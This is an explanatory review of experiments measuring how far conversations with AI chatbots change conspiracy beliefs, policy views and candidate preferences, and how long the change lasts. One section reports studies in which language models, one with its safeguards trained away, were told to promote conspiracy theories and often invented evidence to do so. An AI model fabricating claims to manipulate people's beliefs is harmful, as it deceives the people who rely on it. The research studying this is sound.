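# Experiments on whether conversations with AI durably change moral and political attitudes

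## How the experiments measure a change of mind

A language model is an AI system that is trained on text and produces replies in a conversation, and a chatbot is a product built on one. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which people talk with a language model that argues for or against a conspiracy theory, a government policy, a candidate for office, or a moral judgment. To learn how much the conversation changes opinions and how much of the change lasts, the researchers measure opinions before and after it, and in some studies again weeks or months later. The results matter for elections and for how a society works out its values when many of its members think questions through with a chatbot.

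Most of these experiments follow one design, and their results are hard to judge without knowing it.

### A typical experiment

For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three large experiments with adults in the UK. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online marketplace where people take surveys for pay. Each participant passed a short writing test and read on a consent form that the study might involve talking with an AI. Each was then randomly assigned one political issue, rated their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in a text box.

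The researchers then randomly assigned participants to have a persuasive conversation or not. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured. If their opinions differ afterwards, the cause is either the conversation or chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce. For the persuasive group, the researchers instructed the model to win the participant over to a fixed stance. In many studies, the control group chats with the AI about an unrelated topic, so that time spent with a chatbot cannot by itself explain the result. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the control group discussed impressions of autumn.

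The persuasive conversations in the UK experiments ran for two to ten turns. People could stop after two and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Participants then rated the same statements again, and the researchers told them what the study had been about. In one of the three experiments, the researchers also ran a follow-up survey one month later, asking the same people the same questions.

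### From ratings to an effect

An invented example shows what happens to the ratings. Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre", and chance puts 1,000 in each group. A month later 600 from each group answer again. The average ratings are:

| Group | Before | Right after | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive conversation, all 1,000 | 40 | 52 | |
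| Control conversation, all 1,000 | 40 | 42 | |
| Persuasive conversation, the 600 who returned | 41 | 51 | 46.6 |
| Control conversation, the 600 who returned | 41 | 42 | 43.0 |

The persuasive group rose by 12 points, but the control group also rose by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because being asked the question made people think. The 12-point rise therefore overstates the conversation's effect. The *persuasive effect* is the average difference in opinion, after the conversation, between the people who had the persuasive conversation and the control group. Here it is 52 − 42 = 10 *percentage points* (pp), where a percentage point is one step on the 0–100 scale. The same average could result from everyone shifting by 10 points or from one person in five shifting by 50.

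In practice researchers rarely just subtract. Hackenburg and colleagues fit an equation of this form:

final rating = a + b × (1 for the persuasive group, 0 for control) + c × first rating

The number b is the persuasive effect. Including the first rating makes the estimate of b more precise, because people's views ten minutes earlier predict most of their views afterward. If ratings in the example have a standard deviation of 25 points and the two ratings correlate at 0.8, the unexplained spread falls from 25 points to 15. Without the first rating, the researchers would need almost three times as many participants to get the same precision.

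The *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely opinions spread around their average, and it gives studies that use different scales a common unit. If the SD is 25 points, a ten-point change is an effect of 0.4 SD. But the same change would be 0.8 SD in a sample where people mostly agree to begin with and the SD is only 12.5 points.

Percentage points also can't be compared directly with steps on a rating scale. Velez and colleagues report that one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, moved opinion by 0.36 SD. On their five-point scale that was 0.49 points, or about 12 steps out of 100. When they recoded one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the same conversation shifted it by 21 percentage points. This second figure measures the change in the share of people in favor, so someone who moves from "neutral" to mild support counts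 as one whole vote gained.

It is also not always clear what a step on a scale means. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, reports election experiments in which Americans placed themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). The political scientists Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed the paper, asked whether a 50 meant equal liking, equal dislike, or no interest in either candidate. A person can move toward one candidate on such a scale just by thinking less of the other.

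When people use a chatbot freely over a long period, some of them never encounter the persuasion. The *intent-to-treat effect* is the average effect of being assigned to a persuasive chatbot, whether or not any persuasion reached the person. If the arguments shift attitudes by 10 points among the people they reach, and reach 60 people in 100, the intent-to-treat effect is 6 points. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot raised its subject with just 60% of the people assigned to it, and the intent-to-treat effect was 0.034 SD. Leaving out the other 40% would undo the balance that random assignment created, because people who ask a chatbot for recipes differ from people who discuss the economy with it, and the recipe-seekers would be removed from only one group.

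### How much is left, and how sure anyone can be

The *retained share* is the effect at follow-up divided by the immediate effect in the same people. Among the 1,200 people in the example who returned, the immediate effect was 51 − 42 = 9 points and the later effect was 46.6 − 43.0 = 3.6 points, so the retained share is 3.6 / 9 = 40%. Dividing by 10 points, the immediate effect among all 2,000 participants, would give 36%, but that figure would mix fading with differences between people who returned and people who did not. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore restricted their one-month comparison to participants who had answered both times.

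The 40% looks firmer than it is. With 600 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the immediate effect, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 7.3 to 10.7 points. A month later the first rating predicts opinions less well. If the correlation has dropped to 0.6, the interval for the later effect runs from 1.3 to 5.9. Write I for the immediate effect, F for the effect at follow-up, R for their ratio, and SE for the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. When the two errors are independent, the error of the ratio is roughly

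SE(R) ≈ √(SE(F)² + R² × SE(I)²) / I

Here SE(F) is 1.15 and SE(I) is 0.87, which gives a standard error of 0.13 for the retained share and an interval from 14% to 66%. F and I come from the same people, so their errors tend to run in the same direction, which narrows the interval slightly. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the interval is 18% to 62%.

Smaller studies estimate the share of the effect that lasts much less precisely. If only 100 people per group had come back, the interval would run from below zero to above 100%. A small immediate effect also widens the interval, because the calculation then divides by a small and uncertain number. If the conversation had moved people by 2 points at first, even 600 returning participants per group would be too few to distinguish complete fading from complete persistence. So when one experiment finds that 35% of the effect lasted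 and another finds 45%, the difference is usually not evidence that the second effect was more durable.

### What else could produce such numbers

After nine minutes with a chatbot that was plainly trying to win an argument, a participant who is asked the same question again can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Psychologists call the resulting bias a demand effect. It is a concern in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Comparison with the control group does little to remove this bias, because those participants chatted about autumn and had no such hint.

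Research on canvassing, in which volunteers knock on voters' doors to talk about an issue, offers better safeguards against polite answers. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) measured opinions through what looked like an unrelated university survey, with dozens of questions on other matters, and found no sign that respondents suspected a link to the visit. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) compared two kinds of doorstep talk about unauthorized immigrants. Talks with arguments alone had no detectable effect, but otherwise identical talks had one when the two people also exchanged personal stories. If people had only been trying to please the visitor, both kinds of talk should have shown an effect. AI experiments seldom disguise their purpose, but many compare one persuasive conversation with another, and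 differences between those are harder to explain by politeness. A follow-up survey weeks later also helps, though less than a disguised one would.

Regression to the mean is a simpler problem. People's ratings vary from day to day, so someone who usually answers 60 will sometimes answer 75. If a study admits only people with extreme ratings, many of them will have given a more extreme answer than usual that day, and their average will move back the next time they are asked, even if nobody has argued with them. A control group solves this completely as long as the researchers apply the entry rule before randomly assigning people to groups, because both groups then move back equally far. Similarly, results "among people who initially disagreed" need a control group of people who initially disagreed. A related problem occurs at the ends of the scale, where a person who starts at 100 cannot go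 higher. Nai and Vargiu suggested that Lin and colleagues rerun their analysis without the people who had already given the maximum rating to the candidate the AI was promoting.

Dropout biases the results when it differs between the groups. If people annoyed by the chatbot leave the study, those who remain will look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the UK experiments, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment and before the final rating, with rates differing somewhat across conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues replaced each missing final rating with the person's first rating, which assumes that nobody who left had changed their mind, and their main results held. Losses before a follow-up are usually far larger. Researchers then check whether both groups returned at the same rate and whether the returners had started from similar opinions. Calculating the retained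 share of the effect from the same people at both points makes the fraction consistent, but it cannot restore the balance between groups if selective dropout has upset it.

The participants are volunteers, most of them paid, and some take part more than once. Hackenburg and colleagues counted 76,977 participants across their three experiments but 42,357 different individuals. Researchers usually weight the answers so that the sample matches the census. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this for age, sex and education, their key results were essentially unchanged. But the census doesn't record how willing people are to argue with a chatbot, so weighting can't adjust for that directly. One of the referees for Lin and colleagues suspected that people who choose to spend several minutes arguing with a chatbot are more open to new arguments than most. Hackenburg and colleagues rely on earlier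 research in which effects among online workers correlated strongly with effects in representative samples. A strong correlation is more useful for ranking methods than for estimating the absolute size of any effect. It is also unclear whether people would have such conversations outside a paid survey.

### Two human yardsticks

Campaign advertising gives one standard for judging whether ten points on a 0–100 scale is a large change. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message* (2020), tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In most weeks from March to November, they showed a new sample either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, and asked for opinions straight afterwards. The campaign advertisements moved ratings of the candidate in the intended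 direction by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. The share of people intending to vote for a candidate shifted by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

The experiments also show how misleading a single result can be. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* gives the largest favorable estimate for any one week as 0.432 points, almost nine times the average. A researcher who had run only that week's experiment could have concluded that the advertisement was unusually effective. Coppock and colleagues found little evidence that such variation in the estimates went beyond sampling error, and the errata change none of the paper's conclusions.

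Canvassing is the more hopeful comparison, though some of its early evidence was unreliable. In 2014 a study in the journal *Science* suggested that one short conversation could durably change opinions about gay marriage. The journal retracted it within months, after its first author admitted falsifying some details, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). Broockman and Kalla had uncovered the problems while trying to repeat the work, and they then ran their own experiment in Miami. Canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes, asked them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and invited them to see transgender people's experience in that light. A comparison group got a visit about recycling. Because both groups were visited, the researchers could limit the comparison to the 501 people who came to the door. Their result is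 therefore the effect on voters whom the canvassers reached, not an intent-to-treat effect.

Warmth toward transgender people rose by about 10 points on a 0–100 "feeling thermometer", and the treatment group, which had had the conversation, was still more accepting three months later. Support for a law against discrimination did not differ between the groups in the surveys after three days and three weeks. A difference appeared at six weeks, when the researchers began to define "transgender" in the question. In that survey they also showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws, and support immediately dropped in both groups. By the three-month survey support had recovered, and the groups still differed by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale.

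Later, larger canvassing trials produced lower estimates. Across three experiments with 6,869 voters, Kalla and Broockman found effects of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 SD, and in the experiment on immigration the effect lasted at least four months. With an SD of 25 points on a 100-point scale, 0.08 SD is 2 points. The benchmark for advertising is about one point, measured within minutes. The better-supported benchmark for canvassing is around two points, and that effect lasted for months, so it is fairest to compare it with an AI conversation's effect at follow-up.

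## Conspiracy beliefs: talking people out of them and into them

The best-known experiment on AI persuasion tested whether evidence could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought it could hardly do. It reported an effect several times larger than these benchmarks. A conspiracy theory explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. According to one influential account, such theories satisfy a need for certainty or control, so believers have a motive to ignore counterevidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested the simpler explanation that believers may never have heard a good answer to their own evidence. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can hold the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may not address what convinced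 either of them. A language model can respond to whatever evidence each person brings up.

### The 2024 experiments

In January 2024, American participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, and the participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers kept only participants who gave a rating of at least 50.

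They then randomly assigned 60% of these believers to a conversation about the theory. They gave the model each person's description and rating and instructed it to argue the person out of the belief. The researchers told participants they were talking with an AI. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average, and many of the model's replies were hundreds of words long. The other 40% talked with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. Then everyone rated the sentence again.

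Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the persuasive group than in the control group. However, these participants had rated 15 well-known theories before naming their own, and the list might have prompted some to claim a belief they barely held. In a second experiment, the researchers dropped the list and blocked pasting so that nobody could have a chatbot write the answers. This time the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers detected no rebound at the first experiment's 10-day or two-month follow-up.

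The widely quoted 20% fall is a share of the starting rating, so someone who starts at 80 and falls by that much ends at 64 and still believes the theory. But some people changed much more than the average. In the first experiment, 27% of the persuasive group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

The two effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 or less in the large canvassing trials. This comparison exaggerates the chatbot's advantage, because everyone in the conspiracy experiments started in the upper half of the scale and the SD was therefore only about 15 points. With an SD of 25 points, the same changes would be 0.67 and 0.49. They would still be several times larger than anything canvassers achieved, though the chatbot had the advantage of arguing about matters of fact.

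The effect was smaller among people more attached to their theory. Among those who called it extremely important to their view of the world, the estimated effect was 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). The topic of the theory mattered less, with belief that fraud decided the 2020 US election falling by 10.6 points and belief in COVID-19 theories by 11.8.

Some of the change carried over to theories that the conversation had not covered. Average belief in the 15 listed theories fell by 3.1 points in the persuasive group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. For theories that participants already believed, ratings fell by 9.4 points in the persuasive group and 3.3 in the control group. Regression to the mean would produce a fall like the control group's, so the spillover onto existing beliefs was about 6 points.

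In the second experiment, the researchers also asked participants what they intended to do. After the persuasive conversation, participants were more inclined to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote the theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not detectably fall, but it had been low from the start. The researchers did not check whether participants acted on these intentions.

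The researchers also hired a professional fact-checker to examine all 128 claims that the model made in a set of example conversations covering 11 kinds of theory. The checker rated 127 of them true, one misleading and none false. If the claims were independent, the underlying rate of false claims could still be as high as about 2%. Claims from the same conversation are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, the model was clearly not persuading people by making things up.

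### The correction

In February 2026, the paper won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. Later that year, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers while a journal examines a problem. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the article's rules for excluding participants did not match those in the published analysis code, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. As a result, outsiders had trouble reproducing some of the article's numbers. The three researchers reran the analysis from the raw data and reported that the results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

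On 29 September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in the public repository Dryad, under the title *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The data now include 748 participants who passed the screening in the first experiment, down from the 774 analyzed in the article, and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The original abstract reported 2,190 believers. The corrected analysis uses ordinary standard errors instead of the robust ones described in the article, which allow for uneven scatter in the data. This change affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimates. The results on protests now come only from the second of two survey waves.

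The corrected abstract still reports a reduction of about 20% that remained after two months. The point estimates quoted above are the original ones, and a fuller package on Zenodo, another repository, lists the corrections. The exact decimals matter little. Replication is better evidence that the effect is real, and several other experiments have found it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

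### What in the conversation changes minds

In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand then compared eight versions of the conversation among 1,297 participants. The AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when the researchers told people it was meant to change their minds or asked them to debate it, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Only the version in which it tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence had no detectable effect.

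That result also counts against a demand effect, since the model's aim was just as obvious when it presented no evidence. But with about 160 people per version, a small effect could have gone undetected. The team also found that only reasoning-based tactics statistically accounted for the change in belief. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the tactics the model used within a conversation.

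Reading a list of facts reduces conspiracy belief much less than discussing them with a model. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments 3 to 11 days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and 6 to 8 days after the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Participants who suspected a conspiracy talked with a model about the event, read a list of the known facts, or talked with the model about something else. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the dialogue about the event lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. Compared with the list, it lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points, which implies that the list itself lowered belief by only about one point.

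Tailoring is the obvious explanation for the gap, though a conversation also holds a person's attention longer than a list does. In the Trump experiment, the model had few facts to offer because almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman. Compared with conversations about older theories, it used less evidence and reasoning and more often urged caution while little was known, asked questions, or advised people to rely on credible sources. Belief still fell, so pointing out that nobody has evidence of a plot can apparently partly substitute for the documents used in conversations about older events.

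An AI might also be more persuasive because it belongs to no party and people can back down in front of it without embarrassment. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people by describing GPT-4o to some as an AI and to others as an "expert". The description made no detectable difference. In the expert group, 45% of people later wrote about their partner as if it were human, while 21% suspected an AI. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones, fell by 5. The study had no control conversation, so these figures may include some regression to the mean, but the control groups in 2024 had moved only slightly.

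*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on whether it matters who people think they are talking to. The researchers, based in the Netherlands and Germany, had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Relative to the control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew the chatbot was an AI, and by 13.8 points when it was presented as a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also judged the chatbot to be more neutral when it was presented as a human. The researchers suggest that people are more wary of AI on health, and that public attitudes toward chatbots had worsened since the earlier experiment.

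The size of that gap is uncertain, because the researchers removed 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human. They could screen only the group they had deceived, so the people left in that group may have been more trusting. The 87 had started from similar levels of belief and differed from the rest only in gender, and controlling for gender did not remove the gap. But suspicion could be related to how easily a person changes their mind. Neither experiment supports the idea that people have to know they are talking to a machine for the debunking to work.

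### Other theories and smaller effects

Researchers have since used the same method on beliefs tied more closely to group identity. In an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced the belief. The conversation also made participants who had viewed Jews unfavorably somewhat more favorable toward them.

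Before the 2024 presidential election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested two versions of a chatbot on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had tainted the 2020 election. One version tailored its arguments to the person's information and the other to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Belief fell most among the strongest deniers, which would be surprising if their beliefs were entrenched, but people near the top of a scale also have the most room to come down.

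Later effects have mostly been smaller than those of 2024:

| Experiment | Theories discussed | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024, first experiment | Participant's choice | 16.8 |
| The same, second experiment | Participant's choice | 12.3 |
| The same, supplementary sample | Participant's choice | 11.0 |
| Boissin and colleagues | Participant's choice | 10 (no control group) |
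| Ballot and colleagues, chatbot presented as AI | COVID-19 | 7.9 |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Attempt on Trump | 7.0 |
| The same | Kirk assassination | 7.5 |

Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg posted the AI Trials Observatory, a collection of AI persuasion trials, on Zenodo in November 2026. Velez and colleagues cite its pooled estimate for conspiracy beliefs, a reduction of 0.45 SD across nine trials. In the experiments described here, one SD was usually 15 to 20 points, so 0.45 SD would be roughly seven to nine points, or about half to two-thirds of the reduction the 2024 team found in its two main experiments.

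Several things could explain the difference. The supplementary sample of 2024 and the sample of Boissin and colleagues came from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive, and Boissin and colleagues allowed only two rounds of conversation. Health theories and days-old events may be harder subjects than the Kennedy assassination, the most common topic in 2024. The first study of an effect also often overestimates it, since striking results attract attention. Seven to nine points is the better estimate for a new trial, but it would be more secure if the original researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, had not been involved in most of the trials described here. The experiments by Ballot and colleagues and by Nyhan's group are the clear exceptions.

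### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In all these experiments the model argued against theories that were nearly always false, and where anyone checked its claims, they were nearly always true. The results therefore can't show whether the evidence persuaded people because it was true or only because it looked like evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, separated these explanations by having models argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

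The four experiments included 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated it above 25 and below 75 took part. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Starting with undecided people matters because believers and skeptics differ in many ways. Comparing skeptics the model talked into a theory with believers it talked out of one would have mixed those differences with the effect of the arguments.

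In the first experiment the model was a version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI makes, that had been further trained to strip out its safeguards. The second used the standard GPT-4o. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. For the third, the researchers withdrew that permission and told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four models that were among the most advanced at the time, again with permission to invent. For all but one of them, belief moved as follows:

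| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

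When allowed to lie, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at rebutting it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference, and the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without them. One participant initially thought it 49% likely that the government spreads chemtrails (chemicals supposedly present in aircraft trails) to control behavior. After a conversation in which GPT-4o presented fabricated evidence, the participant's estimate was 99%.

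The two chatbots changed people's beliefs by equal amounts on average, but the changes were distributed differently. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for the theory made many people think there might be something in it, while arguments against it led a smaller number to give it up more completely. In the first two experiments, people also liked the promoting chatbot better, rating its arguments as stronger and saying it was less adversarial and told them more that was new. They had picked a theory they half believed, so the debunking chatbot had to contradict them.

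The accuracy instruction reduced the promoting effect by roughly two-thirds and left the debunking effect about the same. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations meant to promote a theory in which the model did not argue for it. In these conversations, the model often argued against the theory once it began laying out accurate information, and belief fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. It could still select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have explained them.

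The second and third experiments used separate samples, and people in the third were eleven years younger on average, so the comparison between the two is not randomized. The researchers also did not preregister the third experiment separately. But they randomly assigned the direction of argument within it, so the gap between 4.6 and 11.0 points does not depend on the earlier samples. The figures for false claims come from an AI fact-checker with web access, whereas a human professional did the fact-checking in 2024.

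The researchers told the fourth model in the last experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to promote the theory and allowed it to lie, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 16%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. Belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to hear the case for their theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also had no special instruction to remove their safeguards, but they tried to persuade people in 88% to 97% of conversations.

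Every participant who had heard a case for a theory then got a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it dropped by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99 on chemtrails ended at 10. The conditions favored the corrections, which came minutes after the falsehoods, from a model with access to the whole conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would have to come across a correction by chance, perhaps weeks later, and it would be unlikely to address the exact claims that had convinced them.

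The last experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to publish it. After a conversation against the theory, the share of people who would publish a supporting post fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish an opposing one rose by 22. Conversations in favor of the theory had much weaker effects. The share who would publish a supporting post rose by just under 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and by 4 with Gemini.

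The gap may show that people become more careful when their reputation is at stake. Costello and colleagues also cite it as evidence that participants weren't just being agreeable, since agreeable people should have adjusted their posts as well as their ratings. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, because saying that one would publish a dubious claim is riskier than moving a slider. The experiment had no unrelated conversation for comparison, so agreeableness could still explain some of the movement in both directions.

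### Whether truth explains the 2024 result

In the 2026 experiments, people responded to evidence but could not reliably tell whether it was real or invented. *Just the facts* found no effect without evidence, but a claim only had to look factual to persuade. In the GPT-4o experiments, the model made about a dozen concrete, checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted between five and six minutes, which is too fast for anyone to verify them. These results only partly support the hopeful reading that the 2024 study encouraged, in which people give up false beliefs once they hear a good enough case because true claims make better arguments.

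Truth mattered because it affected what the model could argue. A model restricted to accurate statements can find many arguments against a false theory but few for it, and 91% of the theories that participants brought to the 2026 experiments were false. The same mechanism may explain a result from 2024. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret program of experiments on mind control. The model did not detectably reduce belief in these conspiracies, and the result differed significantly from that for other theories. The evidence is weak because so few people were involved, but it is what one would expect if GPT-4 Turbo mostly kept to the facts, which in these cases supported the participants' beliefs.

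The studies are only partly comparable because the 2024 participants believed their theories, while the 2026 participants were undecided. None of the experiments here tested whether a model using false claims could persuade a firm skeptic to believe a conspiracy theory as easily as a model using accurate ones can talk a believer out of it. Among the undecided, whether belief rose or fell depended mostly on the model's instructions and on whether its developer had trained it to refuse them.

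## Policies and candidates: how far opinions move at once

A conspiracy theory is mostly a claim about what happened, so evidence can count directly against it. Opinions about taxes, immigration or a presidential candidate also depend on values and party loyalty, so a chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory might have much less success changing their political views.

In the first political experiments, people read a written message rather than conversing with an AI. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, in *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 people, some of whom read a single persuasive message written by an early language model. Those readers changed their attitudes more than the comparison group did, even on polarized policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) then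 found that GPT-4's messages on polarized American issues were about as persuasive as messages from human persuasion experts. A meta-analysis that pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 also found language models about as persuasive as people on average.

A team led by the political scientist Lisa Argyle (2025) tested whether a conversation persuades people more than a written message by having GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and schools. The conversations worked no better than a single basic argument, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). The elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory in psychology, predicts that conversations should work better, because people who have to ask questions and defend their views think harder about the subject.

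### Policies: 707 issues in the UK

The UK experiments introduced at the start of this report were large enough to measure the gain from conversation precisely. Hackenburg and colleagues ran them between December 2024 and May 2025 with 19 language models and 707 policy positions, and collected 76,977 responses. They chose the first ten positions from YouGov polls, looking for moderate public support and a balance of left and right. For the rest, they gathered topics from YouGov's website, had GPT-4o draft positions on both sides of British politics, and removed the unclear and irrelevant ones. They left out topics that named individual people, so the results apply to policies and not to politicians.

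For each conversation, the researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. These included presenting facts and evidence, telling stories, and appealing to the person's moral values. The plainest was only to be as persuasive as possible.

The persuasive effect averaged 9.4 percentage points overall and 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed with the position. If those people made up half the sample, the other half moved by only 3.6 points, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. These averages include models small enough to run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues also used machine learning to select the 500 conversations in which the combination of model, training and instructions should have worked best. The effect in these conversations was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

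The researchers had some participants read a 200-word message from the same model instead, to measure what conversation added. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved it by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and its conversations by 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, although the GPT-4o figures as printed work out at 48%.

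This contradicts the result of Argyle's team, possibly because of sample size. If opinions vary as much as in the earlier worked example, an experiment needs about 400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a three-point difference. The two teams also used different issues in different countries, so both results could be right for their own setting.

The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, about eight times the effect of a 2016 campaign advertisement, which moved candidate ratings by about 1.2 points on the same scale. Most of that gap can't be due to the back-and-forth, because a static message that takes a minute to read had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o. Participants were paid for their attention, and they answered questions about exactly the position they had just read about. Many had probably never thought much about that position,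 whereas by 2016 most American voters had a settled view of the candidates.

### Candidates: three elections and a ballot measure

Candidates are therefore a harder test. Lin and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election, and another on a 2024 ballot measure in Massachusetts.

In the presidential experiment, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to talk with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They told the models to stay respectful, rely on facts and fit their arguments to the person's stated political preferences. After three rounds of messages, likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris model had moved 3.9 points toward Harris, and likely Harris voters who talked with the pro-Trump model had moved 1.5 points toward Trump.

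A shift of 3.9 points on the Harris-to-Trump scale takes someone from 90 to about 86, so they still support Trump. Across all participants, including those who already preferred the candidate, the effect was two to three points (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The 1.2 points for advertising is also an average over supporters and opponents, so the conversation had about twice the effect of an advertisement. Comparing the advertising figure with the 3.9 points among Trump voters would overstate the AI's advantage. Conversations about policy shifted opinions more than conversations about the candidate's personality.

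In Canada and Poland, the opinions and voting intentions of voters who opposed the candidate the AI was promoting each shifted by about 10 points. That is more than twice the shift among Trump voters. In Massachusetts, the effects on opinions about legalizing psychedelic drugs also reached double digits.

Differences in what people already knew could explain much of this pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier campaign experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. In 2024 Trump was running for the third time, and Americans had been hearing arguments about him for nine years. Probably few people in Massachusetts had heard as much about psychedelics, and the measure was not tied to a candidate. The same explanation would fit the difference within the United States, since Harris had become the candidate only that summer and the pro-Harris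 model had more new information to give people.

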